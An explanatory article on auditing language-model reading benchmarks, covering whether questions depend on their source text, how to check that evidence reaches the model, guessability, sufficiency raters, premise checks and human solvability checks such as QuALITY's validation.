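# Checking whether benchmark questions can be answered from their source text: audits of text dependency and difficulty for language-model evaluations

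## What the audit has to show

A reading benchmark for language models is a set of questions about texts, each with a reference answer. A model receives a text and a question, a program or a judge compares its answer with the reference, and the share of matches is the model's score. Researchers and developers treat that score as a measure of how well the model understands what it reads. An audit checks whether the questions justify that conclusion. The concern that reading questions can be answered without the text predates language models. Education researchers found that students could beat chance on the reading questions of the SAT, the American college admission test, without seeing the passages. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) found that models given only the questions did surprisingly well on several benchmarks.

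### From a correct answer to a claim about understanding

An item is one benchmark question with its source text, its reference answer (the answer the benchmark scores as correct) and, in multiple choice, its answer options. The source text is the passage or document the question writer expects the reader to use to answer the question. Models often see only part of it, because a long document doesn't fit in the context window or because a search system selects a few paragraphs. The evidence is whatever parts of the source text the answer depends on.

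*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes the term "construct validity" from psychology and defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark targets. Its review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) points out that a model can match human accuracy on a reading test without anyone being able to show that it comprehended the passages, because most datasets are never checked to confirm that solving a question takes the skill it was written for. A shortcut is any way of reaching the correct answer without using that skill.

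For each item, then, an audit asks four things:

- Is the evidence in the text that the model sees?
- Can a competent reader who has that text reach the one correct answer?
- Can someone reach the answer without the text?
- Does the answer take more than span lookup, that is, more than finding a phrase that matches the question and copying what stands there or beside it?

An audit has to check separately whether the text contains the evidence and whether readers answer correctly, because a reader can give the right answer without the evidence. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the accompanying text held enough information to answer them. When it did not, leading models still answered 35–62% of the questions correctly. Some of those successes were recall from training, some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and some were sorting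 errors, because the AI rater that did the sorting was only 93% accurate. The text can also contain the evidence while the question's wording leaves two answers open.

Good results on all four would still not show that a test made for people is valid for models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do, which inspecting the items cannot establish. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), an audit of life-science benchmarks, aims only to find out what a score depends on when the auditor changes something specific, and leaves open whether the system can reason in general.

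### A passage and four items

An invented passage makes the distinctions easier to hold on to.

The Osker Line runs a ferry between the port of Velm and the island of Osker from April to October. The first boat leaves Velm at 7:40. A day ticket costs 14 crowns, and children under six travel free. The crossing takes 35 minutes in either direction. The harbour master cancels sailings in high winds, because a rolling deck can throw passengers off their feet. Last spring the company replaced its boat with a larger one.

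| Item | Question | Options | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How much does a day ticket cost? | 9 crowns; 14 crowns; 21 crowns; 30 crowns | 14 crowns |
| B | When does the first boat of the day from Velm reach Osker? | 7:40; 8:05; 8:15; 8:40 | 8:15 |
| C | Why does the harbour master cancel sailings in high winds? | The ticket office is closed; passengers could get hurt; the boat would arrive too early; the islanders dislike visitors | Passengers could get hurt |
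| D | How many passengers can the new boat carry? | 90; 120; 180; 240 | 180 |

Span lookup can answer item A. The price is next to the words "day ticket", so a program can get the item right by searching for the question's words and copying the nearest number, without understanding the passage. The item still depends on the text, because nobody can know the fare without the passage. It tests whether a model can find information in a text, which is fine if the benchmark's makers claim no more than that.

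Answering item B requires two facts from different sentences and some simple addition. The answer, 8:15, does not appear in the passage. A model that copies the time next to "first boat of the day" will choose 7:40, which is one of the options.

The passage contains the answer to item C, but anyone who has been on a boat could answer without reading it, and the other three options are implausible. Item D can't be answered from the passage, which mentions a larger boat but not its capacity. The question writer took the answer, 180, from a company leaflet that is not part of the source text. A careful reader can only reply that the passage doesn't give the answer, and the benchmark marks that reply wrong.

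Items like C and D appear in ordinary test material. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, examined German multiple-choice items, some written by people and some by language models. The guessable items mostly asked about widely known events. When readers failed an item despite having the text, the most common cause was a wrong reference answer, followed by unclear options and then missing evidence.

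### Answerability and guessability

Answerability is whether a competent reader who has the text can reach the one correct answer. Auditors measure it as accuracy with the text. If annotators answer the question and also judge whether it is clear, this is called a solvability check. QuALITY, a benchmark on long texts, used one. Guessability is how often a person or model that has not seen the text answers the item correctly. For models, auditors usually measure it with a closed-book run, in which the model gets the question and any options but no source text.

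| | Low guessability | High guessability |
|---|---|---|
| **High answerability** | Items A and B. A correct answer is evidence that the model used the text. | Item C. A model earns the point whether or not it reads, so general knowledge raises the score. |
| **Low answerability** | Item D. Careful readers fail or guess, so a fault in the item lowers the score. | The text leads readers away from the reference answer, and the score rewards ignoring the text. |

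A question can fall in the bottom right cell simply because its reference answer is out of date. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, audited questions on Mexican financial regulation and found one where the law had changed. The source text gave the current amount, but the reference answer gave the old one. All four models gave the current amount and were marked wrong, while a model that recited the old amount from memory would have been marked correct.

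The top right cell can also mislead. If the passage had not explained why sailings stop in high winds, readers would still have answered item C correctly from common sense, and the item's measured answerability would have stayed high. The table does not distinguish such an item from one whose passage contains the evidence, so someone has to check the text itself. In the Mexican benchmark, Hu and colleagues found nine items that at least one model answered correctly even though the retrieved text lacked the answer.

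"Low guessability" means that accuracy without the source text is close to chance. With k options and one correct answer, chance is 1/k, or 25% for the ferry items. If the test taker judges each option separately as true or false, chance is 50% per option. For free written answers, it is usually near zero. General knowledge can raise a guesser's accuracy above chance even when they don't know the answer, since someone who can rule out two of four options is right half the time. A single correct blind answer doesn't prove that an item is guessable, because it may be luck. Even three independent guessers will all answer a given four-option item correctly with probability 1/64, so about sixteen of a thousand sound items would look guessable by chance.

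Subtracting one measurement from the other gives a single number, which Säuberli and Clematide call text informativity:

text informativity = answerability − guessability

In their procedure, people answer first without the text and then again after seeing it. Suppose readers of the ferry passage got item B right 95% of the time with the passage and 25% without it. Its text informativity, the difference between the two, would be 0.70. Item C might be answered correctly 100% of the time with the passage and 95% without it, which gives 0.05. Item D might score zero because everybody picks at random both times. Text informativity is an estimate of text dependency, the degree to which a correct answer requires the source text (reading researchers call this passage dependence).

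The subtraction matters because accuracy with the text doesn't show how well a system would score without it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the text. If one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the text adds five times as much to the first system's score as to the second's.

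When guessing is at chance, the highest possible text informativity is 1 minus the chance level, or 0.75 with four options and 0.5 with true/false judgements. The human-written German items scored 0.294 with human test takers and the items written by the language model Llama 2 scored 0.187, both on the true/false scale, so neither score is as low as it first looks. Instructions may also affect the results. When Hu and colleagues removed the text from items known to contain their evidence, accuracy fell by 63 to 81 percentage points in each of the ten models tested. The models depended heavily on the text, but some of the drop may have occurred because they were allowed to decline instead of guessing when they had no text.

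Text informativity also does not detect span lookup, so item A would score as well as item B. Säuberli and Clematide acknowledge that their measure cannot identify a correct option that repeats the wording of the text.

### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Tests of answerability and guessability either show the whole text or withhold it. To learn which sentences an answer depends on, an auditor has to test parts of the text separately. Evidence is sufficient if the question can be answered from it alone, and necessary if the question can't be answered without it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures a similar pair of properties. It first shows a model only the passages marked as grounds for an answer, then deletes those passages from the text and records how far the model's confidence falls.

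*CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating test sets for search systems, has a version that suits benchmark items. Let r(S) be 1 if a reader answers correctly from the text S and 0 if not, and let Eᵢ be the marked evidence of item i. Over N items,

sufficiency = (1/N) × Σ r(Eᵢ)

which is the share of items that the reader solves from the marked evidence alone. Necessity is then computed only on the items that passed. It is the share of their pieces of evidence whose removal turns the correct answer into a wrong one.

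For item B, the departure time and the crossing time are each necessary, and together they are sufficient. For item C, the clause about the rolling deck is sufficient but unnecessary, because the item can still be answered without it. Item D has no sufficient evidence. If the passage gave the ticket price twice, either sentence would be sufficient for item A, and removing one at a time would show neither to be necessary, even though the item couldn't be answered with both removed. *CoverSynth* warns that repeated evidence can have this effect. Sufficiency also depends on the reader. On TechQA, a set of technical questions written by people, the test reader solved only 61% of items from the marked evidence, which could be due to a weak reader just as easily as to insufficient evidence.

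Joren and colleagues use "sufficient" in a looser sense. They call a text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one, because they want a test that works without a reference answer. If the ferry passage gave 14 crowns and the reference answer was 12, the passage would still meet their definition. An audit has a reference answer, so it should use the stricter sense, as Hu and colleagues did when they asked whether the text contained every fact the reference answer depends on.

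### Why difficulty is a separate question

An item's statistical difficulty is how rarely test takers get it right. Items B and D could both come out as difficult, but for different reasons. Item B, if it is difficult, is difficult because it takes a step of reasoning, so more capable models should do better on it. Item D is a defective item, which is one with a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or missing evidence. Even a more capable model could get it right only by guessing or by already knowing the leaflet.

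An automatic check may not separate the two either, because searching the passage for "8:15" fails just as searching for "180" does. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, found this problem in a benchmark of 470 questions on company financing documents, where a person had read each document in full but the models saw an excerpt. A search for the supporting quotes flagged 36 items. The evidence was missing from the excerpt in 17 of them, but in another 17 the excerpt held every number needed to calculate the answer.

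The share of a benchmark's hardest items that are defective varies widely. In the Mexican benchmark, two models had both failed 16 items, and Hu and colleagues could not attribute any of these failures to the models: 13 items lacked the evidence needed to answer them, one had the outdated reference answer, and two were so badly constructed that they were set aside for human review. AI agents made those judgements, and no human expert has confirmed them. *MMGist* (2026) covers a much larger pool of 23,250 items that combine images and text. All twelve models tested failed 695 of them, and manual checking found defects in 27.8% of those. An item that every model fails is therefore worth checking, but the failure alone doesn't justify deleting it, because deleting such items unread would remove the best questions along with the defective ones.

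### The order of an audit

Computer time is cheap and careful readers are expensive, which mostly decides the order. The makers of *RECON* (2026), a benchmark on long case files, put all 1,604 of their questions to three models closed-book and removed 190. For *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a program checked the reference answers of the whole set, while three annotators reviewed a sample of 200 items. A sensible sequence is:

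1. Search the text the model receives for the evidence of every item.
2. Run every item closed-book and compare the results with chance.
3. Scan questions and options for copied phrases and other shortcuts.
4. Have annotators solve a random sample, every flagged item and every item that all models miss.
5. Remove or alter the evidence in the surviving items and see whether the answers change.

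## Checking that the evidence is in the text the model receives

The person who writes a reference answer often works from a different text than the one the model receives. An auditor should therefore first check exactly what the model receives and whether it contains the evidence for the answer.

### How evidence goes missing

Probity, the benchmark of financing documents that Alam audited, is a typical case. The label writer recorded the reference answers and took supporting quotes from the full filings, but the models received only excerpts called windows. The stored filings average about 53 kilobytes and the windows about 1.5, and the procedure did not ensure that the quote fell inside the window.

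Evidence also goes missing when a program cuts a text to a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) or when a retrieval system picks the wrong passages. Joren and colleagues used an AI rater to estimate how often models get enough text to answer. The rater judged the text sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, whose makers chose supporting web pages by hand, and for about 44% in HotpotQA, where a search system supplied five snippets per question. The length limit mattered less. Raising it from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens helped modestly, and raising it further to 10,000 added almost nothing.

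Some datasets pair questions with text that doesn't answer them. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reread questions whose reference answer was "yes" or "no" and marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from BoolQ-X as unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage, which was about Nintendo 64 games, didn't mention Australia. A model that guesses on such questions is right about half the time, so its score gives little indication of the problem.

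### Matching quotes

If every item comes with a supporting quote, a program can do the first pass. Alam's procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Find the source document by its content. File names and item numbers can point to the wrong file, or to none.
2. Search the source document for the quote. If the label writer joined two passages with an ellipsis or inserted words in brackets, search for each piece separately, because the joined version occurs nowhere.
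3. Search the text that the model receives for the same pieces.
4. Record "verified present", "verified absent" or "not checkable" for each item.
5. Sort the failures into items whose evidence is absent and items whose answer the reader has to compute from numbers that are present.

The third result in step 4 is easy to leave out. In Probity, Alam found 416 quotes present and 5 absent, but could not check the other 49, a tenth of the benchmark. A report with only two categories would have had to count those 49 as passes or failures without knowing which they were.

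Steps 2 and 3 find different faults. Of the 36 items that failed, 31 failed only because the quote was outside the window, 2 only because it was missing from the source text, and 3 for both reasons. An audit that searched only the source documents would have missed the 31.

The checking program can be wrong too. Alam's first version looked up documents by item number, although the files were stored under company and filing numbers. It never opened the documents for 150 of the 470 items and silently skipped the quote check on them. It also searched for joined quotes as a single string and wrongly flagged 8 items. Alam found both bugs by examining the rejected items; the pass rate hadn't revealed them. Running the program first on a few items known to be good and a few known to be bad would catch most errors of this kind, and Alam's list of checks for benchmark makers includes testing on known-good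 input.

Quotes that a language model wrote need a looser match, because models often change a word or a comma when they copy. Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe a tool that generates questions from documents and requires the generating model to cite passages for each answer. The tool scores a citation c against the source by finding the stretch of text s that resembles it most:

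match(c) = max over s of 2 × LCS(c, s) / (|c| + |s|)

Here |c| and |s| are lengths in characters, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both c and s. An exact copy scores 1. The tool averages the scores of an item's citations and keeps the item if the average is above 0.85.

Fuzzy matching catches invented citations but can miss small changes that matter. If the ferry passage says "A day ticket costs 14 crowns" and the citation reads "A day ticket costs 19 crowns", only one character out of 28 differs and the citation scores 0.96. Averaging can also obscure a bad citation, since three exact citations and one that scores 0.5 average 0.875. An auditor who uses fuzzy matching should require numbers, dates and names to match exactly and check the lowest score as well as the average.

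A good match also doesn't show that the answer follows from the quote. Shashidhar and colleagues had three trained annotators judge whether each of 2,000 of the generated questions was clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text alone. About 85% passed by majority vote. These questions had already passed the citation filter, so roughly one in seven had well-matched citations but still failed.

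### What the Probity audit found

Of the 36 flagged items, 17 had windows that lacked the evidence, and another 17 needed a calculation from numbers in the window. Each calculation produces an ownership percentage, and the stored "quote" for these items was the label writer's own working. The last 2 items had complete windows, but Alam could not trace their labels to any stored document.

Item B, on the ferry timetable, would fail in the same way as the calculations. If the label writer recorded "7:40 plus 35 minutes is 8:15" as the support, no search would find it in the text. Storing the departure time and the crossing time as separate quotes, and searching for each, would fix this. Alam recommends doing so in any future version of Probity.

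Deleting every item that a quote search flags would be a mistake. Alam's main results exclude all 36 flagged items, which removes eight of the benchmark's 60 tasks entirely. Seven of those eight involve calculating ownership shares or payouts, so the exclusion removes most of the benchmark's arithmetic, including at least 17 items whose evidence was in the text the model received.

Alam also tested whether missing evidence makes models inconsistent. Each of twelve model configurations answered every item 20 times, and Alam counted an item as unstable for a configuration unless all 20 answers matched.

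| Items | Number | Share unstable | 95% interval, all pairs treated as independent | 95% interval, resampling whole items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 427 | 0.087 | 0.080–0.095 | 0.077–0.098 |
| All flagged | 36 | 0.255 | 0.216–0.298 | 0.185–0.329 |
| Evidence absent | 17 | 0.338 | 0.277–0.406 | 0.201–0.495 |
| Answer computed | 17 | 0.186 | 0.139–0.245 | 0.157–0.216 |

The intervals in the last column are the ones to use. Models tend to have trouble with the same items, and the first set of intervals ignores this by treating 36 items answered by twelve configurations as 432 separate observations. The intervals in the last column are wider in every row except the last, where the items closely resemble one another. Flagged items are still clearly less stable than clean ones on these intervals.

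The difference between the two kinds of flagged item is much less certain. Four of the 17 "evidence absent" items were calculations whose windows contained the full working, but Alam left them in that group when reporting instability. The share for the other 13 is 0.237. The published rates imply that the four misfiled items were unstable about two-thirds of the time. Moving them to the computed group would raise its share to about 0.28, higher than the share for items with no evidence. Probity's data therefore don't show that absent evidence causes more inconsistency than arithmetic does.

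Models were also less accurate on flagged items, with 72.2% correct against 90.9% on the rest when each model was scored on its most frequent answer. Among items with numeric answers, instability was 0.283 for flagged items and 0.093 for the rest, so the gap is not explained just by most flagged items having numeric answers. Alam could not compare flagged and unflagged items within the same kind of task, because the audit had flagged 25 of the 33 items on ownership tables.

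The best test was an experiment in which Alam cut the windows again so that they contained the evidence. Before running it, Alam wrote down a prediction that instability would fall below 0.161, roughly halfway between the flagged and clean rates. Only 10 of the 17 items in the evidence-absent group were eligible, because the four calculations didn't need the repair and three items had quotes that appeared nowhere in the stored document. Alam kept the new windows the same length as the old ones so that extra text could not affect the result. All twelve configurations then answered each item another 20 times.

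The prediction failed. Instability fell from 0.267 to 0.208, but the interval for the 0.058 drop runs from −0.049 to 0.165, which includes no change. The repair had worked as intended. For the eight of ten items with numeric answers, none of the old windows stated the number, and all the new ones did. Alam withdrew the causal claim and now reports only a correlation. Ten items are too few to show that better windows never help. But an auditor shouldn't check for unstable answers instead of looking for the evidence, or assume that an item is sound because models answer it consistently.

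The 36 flagged items affected one of the benchmark's findings. Alam had measured how much models agree on which items are unstable, and leaving out the flagged items reduced that agreement by about a fifth. Models can look alike partly because they all received the same incomplete text.

### When the answer is not written in the text

An even simpler check is to search for the reference answer instead of a quote, but this rejects sound items such as B and would accept item A from an excerpt that mentioned only a bicycle ticket for 14 crowns. Joren and colleagues tried this search on 115 hand-labelled question-and-text pairs. It missed about a quarter of the sufficient texts, and 13% of the texts it accepted were insufficient.

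*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found something similar for the intermediate facts in multi-step questions. A classifier trained to predict whether a needed fact was available reached 54.7% accuracy when its training labels came from string matching and 63.6% when they came from a language model acting as judge. These figures are indirect evidence about the quality of the labels, since they measure the classifier's accuracy.

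One alternative is to have a model answer the question from the evidence alone. *Beyond Context Length* (2026), which collects evidence for long-document questions, gives a model the question and the selected passages but withholds the full text and the reference answer. Withholding the reference answer matters because a model that has already seen the answer "8:15" can easily find a reason why the passage supports it. The procedure also expands any passage taken from a table to include the whole table and its headers, since a cell containing only "14" can't support an answer on its own.

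A correct answer in this test suggests that the evidence is sufficient, as long as the model didn't already know the answer, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model is weak. *NovelHopQA* (2025), a benchmark on long novels, ran seven models on the passages behind each question and discarded every question that any of them missed. All seven averaged above 90%, but if each had missed a different 5% of the sound questions, this rule would have discarded 35% of them. The rule makes sense for a benchmark that studies how models perform when the same passages are part of a much longer text. An audit has to separate broken questions from hard ones, so it is better to send a question to a human reader when most models fail it and keep it when at least one strong model repeatedly answers it correctly.

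The other option is to ask a model whether the text is sufficient. Joren and colleagues built a rater by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with the question and the text but no reference answer. After one worked example, they instruct the model to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the question and any arithmetic, answer them one by one, and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The people who labelled the test pairs followed a fairly strict definition of sufficiency. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

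| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | No | 93.0% | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% | 0.885 | 0.871 |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| Model that tests whether the text implies the reference answer | Yes | 82.6% | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| Search for the reference answer | Yes | 80.9% | 0.870 | 0.758 |

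Precision is the share of texts rated sufficient that were in fact sufficient, and recall is the share of sufficient texts that were rated sufficient. The best rater made eight mistakes in 115 cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

When defects are rare, even a rater with 93% accuracy can flag more sound items than defective ones. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items lack the evidence needed to answer them, and the rater is wrong 7% of the time on both defective and sound items. It will flag about 46 of the 50 defective items, along with about 66 sound ones. A person should therefore read the flagged items before any are deleted.

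The rater's accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Joren and colleagues also ran it on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take two to four steps, using the subset that its makers label answerable. The rater called the text insufficient for 55.4% of these questions. Either many of them are defective or the rater is too strict about chains of reasoning. The 115 test pairs don't show which, because none came from MuSiQue. A GPT-4 model correctly answered 61.4% of the items rated insufficient, which makes the second explanation more likely, although some of those answers will have come from memory.

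Multi-step questions are a particular problem for raters that read a text in pieces. FLAMe can't process long texts, so Joren and colleagues split them into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole text as sufficient if any one chunk was. When a question needs two facts that fall in different chunks, neither chunk is sufficient by itself. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured the effect of scoring passages separately on 200 HotpotQA questions, using the probability that a scoring method ranks a supporting text above an unsupporting one (0.5 is chance). Scoring single passages gave 0.664. Joining the two passages that held the evidence gave 0.881 with the same model and questions. A rater for multi-step questions should therefore receive all the text at once.

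Judging passages separately is useful when a question is meant to require several steps. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) generates such questions and rejects any that can be answered from a single passage, because they don't need the steps they were written to test.

Auditors can measure a rater's accuracy on their own benchmark before relying on its ratings. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) creates insufficient items by deleting the known supporting passages from answerable ones. A good rater should change its verdict from sufficient to insufficient when those passages are removed. The method first removes questions that models can answer without any text, because a model that remembers the answer may rate the text sufficient even when the supporting passages are missing.

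### Questions that assume something false

A question can match the text closely and still be defective. Suppose a ferry from Velm to Osker runs only from April to October, and a benchmark asks how long the January crossing takes, with 35 minutes as the reference answer. The passage says the crossing takes 35 minutes, so the item passes a quote search, and a model that accepts the question's premise will answer "35 minutes" even though there is no January crossing.

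A premise audit looks for such errors by checking what the question assumes. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) publish a prompt for this in *GACC-Bench*, a benchmark of how well models compress long texts. The prompt tells a model to go through every clause, condition, name, date, quantity and comparison in the question and classify each assumption as supported, or as unsupported or contradicted. For each supported assumption, the model must cite a short passage that a person can verify. The prompt also forbids the model to answer the question or silently correct it, as models otherwise tend to do with a slip like "January".

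A premise audit can't replace a check for sufficient evidence. Item D, on the new boat's capacity, passes the premise audit because it assumes only that there is a new boat, which the passage supports. But the capacity isn't in the passage, so the item can't be answered from it.

Liu and colleagues combined the two checks with several others. They kept a question only if models answered it correctly in repeated attempts with the full text. If a question combined facts, the selected passages alone also had to be enough to answer it. On the finished benchmark of 2,571 questions, a test model scored 99.38% with the full text and 6.46% without any text. The first figure is high partly because Liu and colleagues had already removed the questions that models failed with the full text. It shows that the remaining questions are answerable, but it doesn't measure how many sound questions the filter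 removed.

### Items that are meant to be unanswerable

Some benchmarks deliberately include questions that can't be answered from the text, to test whether a model declines to answer them. The best-known early example is SQuAD 2.0, introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). It added over 50,000 such questions to an existing reading benchmark, written by crowdworkers to look like answerable ones. A strong system of the time scored 86% on the original benchmark and 66% on SQuAD 2.0, measured by F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference.

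*REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 89,770 questions about 17,954 invented documents. The question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document, so some of their questions asked for things the document didn't contain. Other annotators then looked for the answers in the full document and tagged a question as unanswerable if they found none. They tagged between 20.6% and 21.0% of the questions as unanswerable in each of the benchmark's five parts.

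*NeoQA* (2025), which uses invented news events, deliberately removes evidence. For two-step questions, it leaves out the fact that links the steps, the fact that contains the answer, or both. For item B, that would mean deleting the departure time, the crossing time, or both. The auditor then knows exactly what is missing, which the other two methods don't guarantee.

For all these items the check is reversed, so an item is defective if the text contains an answer. Showing that an answer is absent is harder than showing that one is present, because it requires reading everything the model receives rather than finding one quote. Searching for the answer string doesn't help when there is no reference answer, and even a careful annotator might tag item B as unanswerable because no arrival time appears in the passage. The *REPLIQA* annotators had to copy out a supporting paragraph for each answerable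 question but needed no similar proof to tag a question as unanswerable. They earned the same either way, so a tired annotator had a reason to stop looking early.

To narrow the search, the auditor can run a sufficiency rater on every item labelled unanswerable and read those whose text it rates sufficient. The auditor should also read items where several models independently give the same answer instead of declining. Alam used a similar signal on ordinary items, listing seven where nearly all the models agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference. Rereading showed that all seven allowed two answers, in one case because the window had cut a clause short. Agreement among models is a reason to reread the text, but it doesn't show that the models are right.

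Questions labeled "unanswerable" should also come with a reason. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions with that label from two datasets and six languages. Some had answers elsewhere on the web, but the dataset had supplied the wrong article. Others rested on a false premise or were too vague to tell what the person wanted to know. Declining to answer is correct in all these cases, but only the clear questions test whether the model detects that the text lacks the answer.

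Scores for answerable and unanswerable items should appear separately, because a model that declined every question in *REPLIQA* would be right about a fifth of the time. Shortening the text leaves unanswerable items unanswerable but can remove the evidence for answerable ones. The benchmark will then mark a model wrong for correctly responding that the text doesn't give the answer. Whenever a benchmark changes its excerpt length or retrieval system, the auditor has to repeat the evidence search for the answerable items. If the new text is longer or comes from other documents, the auditor also has to recheck the unanswerable ones.

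## Having annotators solve the items

A text search can confirm that the evidence is present, but not that the question has only one answer. Suppose an item on the ferry passage asks "When does the Osker ferry start?", with 7:40 as the reference answer and "in April" among the other options. The passage supports both, so the item passes a text search. People who try to answer it will split between the two options, which is a good reason to review the wording. A solvability check collects such attempts across a sample of items.

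### Setting up the check

The following procedure suits most reading benchmarks:

1. Recruit people who read the language well and had no part in writing the items. Test them first on a passage where some questions are deliberately defective.
2. Give each item to at least three of them, working separately. Show them the text that the models receive, the question and the options in random order. Withhold the reference answer and all model results.
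3. After each answer, ask whether the question is clear and has exactly one correct answer. If the reader says no, ask what is wrong with it.
4. Compare the readers' majority answer with the reference answer. If they differ, reread the text before deciding which is right.
5. Repair or drop items that have no majority answer, and items that most readers call unclear or unanswerable. Record the reason for each.

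Withholding the reference answer matters as much for people as for models, because a reader who expects 7:40 will find it in the passage and may not notice that "in April" also fits. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that suit a described character, checked items both with and without the reference answer in view. A Claude model that saw the reference answers approved all 673 items. When three people chose answers for 176 of those items without seeing the reference answers, all three picked the reference answer on 157, and only two did on the other 19. Reviewers later approved the 19 without changes, so they may all be sound, but the model's check had not flagged any of them for review.

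Three readers is a practical minimum. If each reader answers a sound item correctly 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right on 97.2% of sound items with three readers and 99.1% with five. The check would then wrongly flag about 28 sound items per thousand with three readers and about 9 with five. Real readers tend to get the same items wrong, so extra readers help less than this calculation suggests.

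Expert readers disagree too. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2025), three specialists in reading tests rated 357 model-written questions and agreed on general quality 87–90% of the time. The specialists also wrote the paper, so they were judging their own method's output. An audit is more convincing if the readers have no stake in the result.

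Withholding the model results from reviewers prevents uneven scrutiny. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit of Mexican regulatory questions was not blind to these results. They assigned a dedicated reviewing agent to each of the 16 items that two models had both failed, but gave the other 119 a lighter check. Closer checking tends to uncover more faults, so an audit like this can exaggerate how many of the models' failures are due to bad items.

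### QuALITY's untimed validation

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) ran the best-documented large solvability check. They tested *QuALITY*, their benchmark of four-option questions about English stories and articles, which average 5,159 tokens. Two hired writers each wrote ten questions per text, and crowdworkers then read the whole text and answered all 20.

Of the 148 crowdworkers who took the qualification test, 45 passed. The test had a passage of about 3,000 words and ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, a worker had to get no more than one of the clear questions wrong, identify at least one of the ambiguous ones, and rate at least half of the clear ones as clear. The last condition excluded workers who marked every question as ambiguous.

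Three workers answered each item in the training set, and five answered each item in the development and test sets, where errors matter more. After every answer came three further questions:

- Is the question answerable and unambiguous? Workers could reply that one option was the most correct, that two or more were equally correct, or that the question was unclear or unrelated to the passage.
- How much of the passage does a reader need in order to answer? The choices were a sentence or two, a long paragraph or two, at least a third, and most or all of it.
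- Which of the options you did not select was the best distractor, that is, the most tempting wrong answer?

Only the question about answerability affected whether an item stayed in the benchmark. Pang and colleagues passed the other replies on to the question writers as feedback.

They chose each reference answer by majority vote, counting the original writer as one voter. With three readers and one writer, an answer needed three of the four votes, so two readers could confirm the writer's answer, but all three had to agree on another answer to overturn it. The voted answer differed from the writer's on 274 questions, about 4% of the total. They kept a question if it had a majority answer and most readers had called it answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) met both conditions.

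Pang and colleagues also monitored the readers. They assumed that anyone who disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a passage's questions had misunderstood the passage, and they gave it to someone else. They removed 11 workers for low accuracy, and replaced all the answers of anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round.

The pay scheme may have made the items look clearer than they were. Readers earned a 50-cent bonus for each question if both their answer and their judgment of whether it was answerable matched the majority's. Most questions were sound, so a reader who noticed a subtle ambiguity risked losing the bonus by reporting it. An auditor could instead plant a few defective items among the real ones and pay readers for finding them.

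To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions from 20 passages. The readers' majority answer matched the reference on 93.5% of the questions. Evaluations often compare this majority-vote figure with the accuracy of a model's single answers. The majority answer did not match the reference on about 24 questions, all of which had already passed validation. Some of these mismatches are probably reader errors and others are probably due to faulty questions, so a difference of a point or two between models that both score above 93% is hard to interpret.

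The new readers rated 98.5% of the same questions as answerable and unambiguous, but their majority answer was correct on five percentage points fewer. Having people answer a question is therefore a better check than asking them whether it is sound. Neither method catches an item like C, which readers can answer without the passage, and Säuberli and Clematide found that annotators rate such items highly.

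The whole process, including the time test described below and the questions that Pang and colleagues later discarded, cost $9.10 per question. Auditing existing items is cheaper because nobody has to write them. Readers earned an average of $14.63 for a passage with 20 questions, or about 73 cents per answer, so three readings of an item would cost about $2.20 before any platform fees. The price per answer would be higher with only one question per text, because the reader would spend almost as long reading for a single answer.

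### The 45-second test

Pang and colleagues wanted questions that a person couldn't answer by skimming or searching for keywords. They had five workers try each question under a time limit, a step the paper calls speed validation. Workers could study the question and options for as long as they liked. They then had 40 seconds with the text, with keyword search allowed, and another 5 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. A question counted as hard if most of the five got it wrong or ran out of time. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 (49.9%) were hard.

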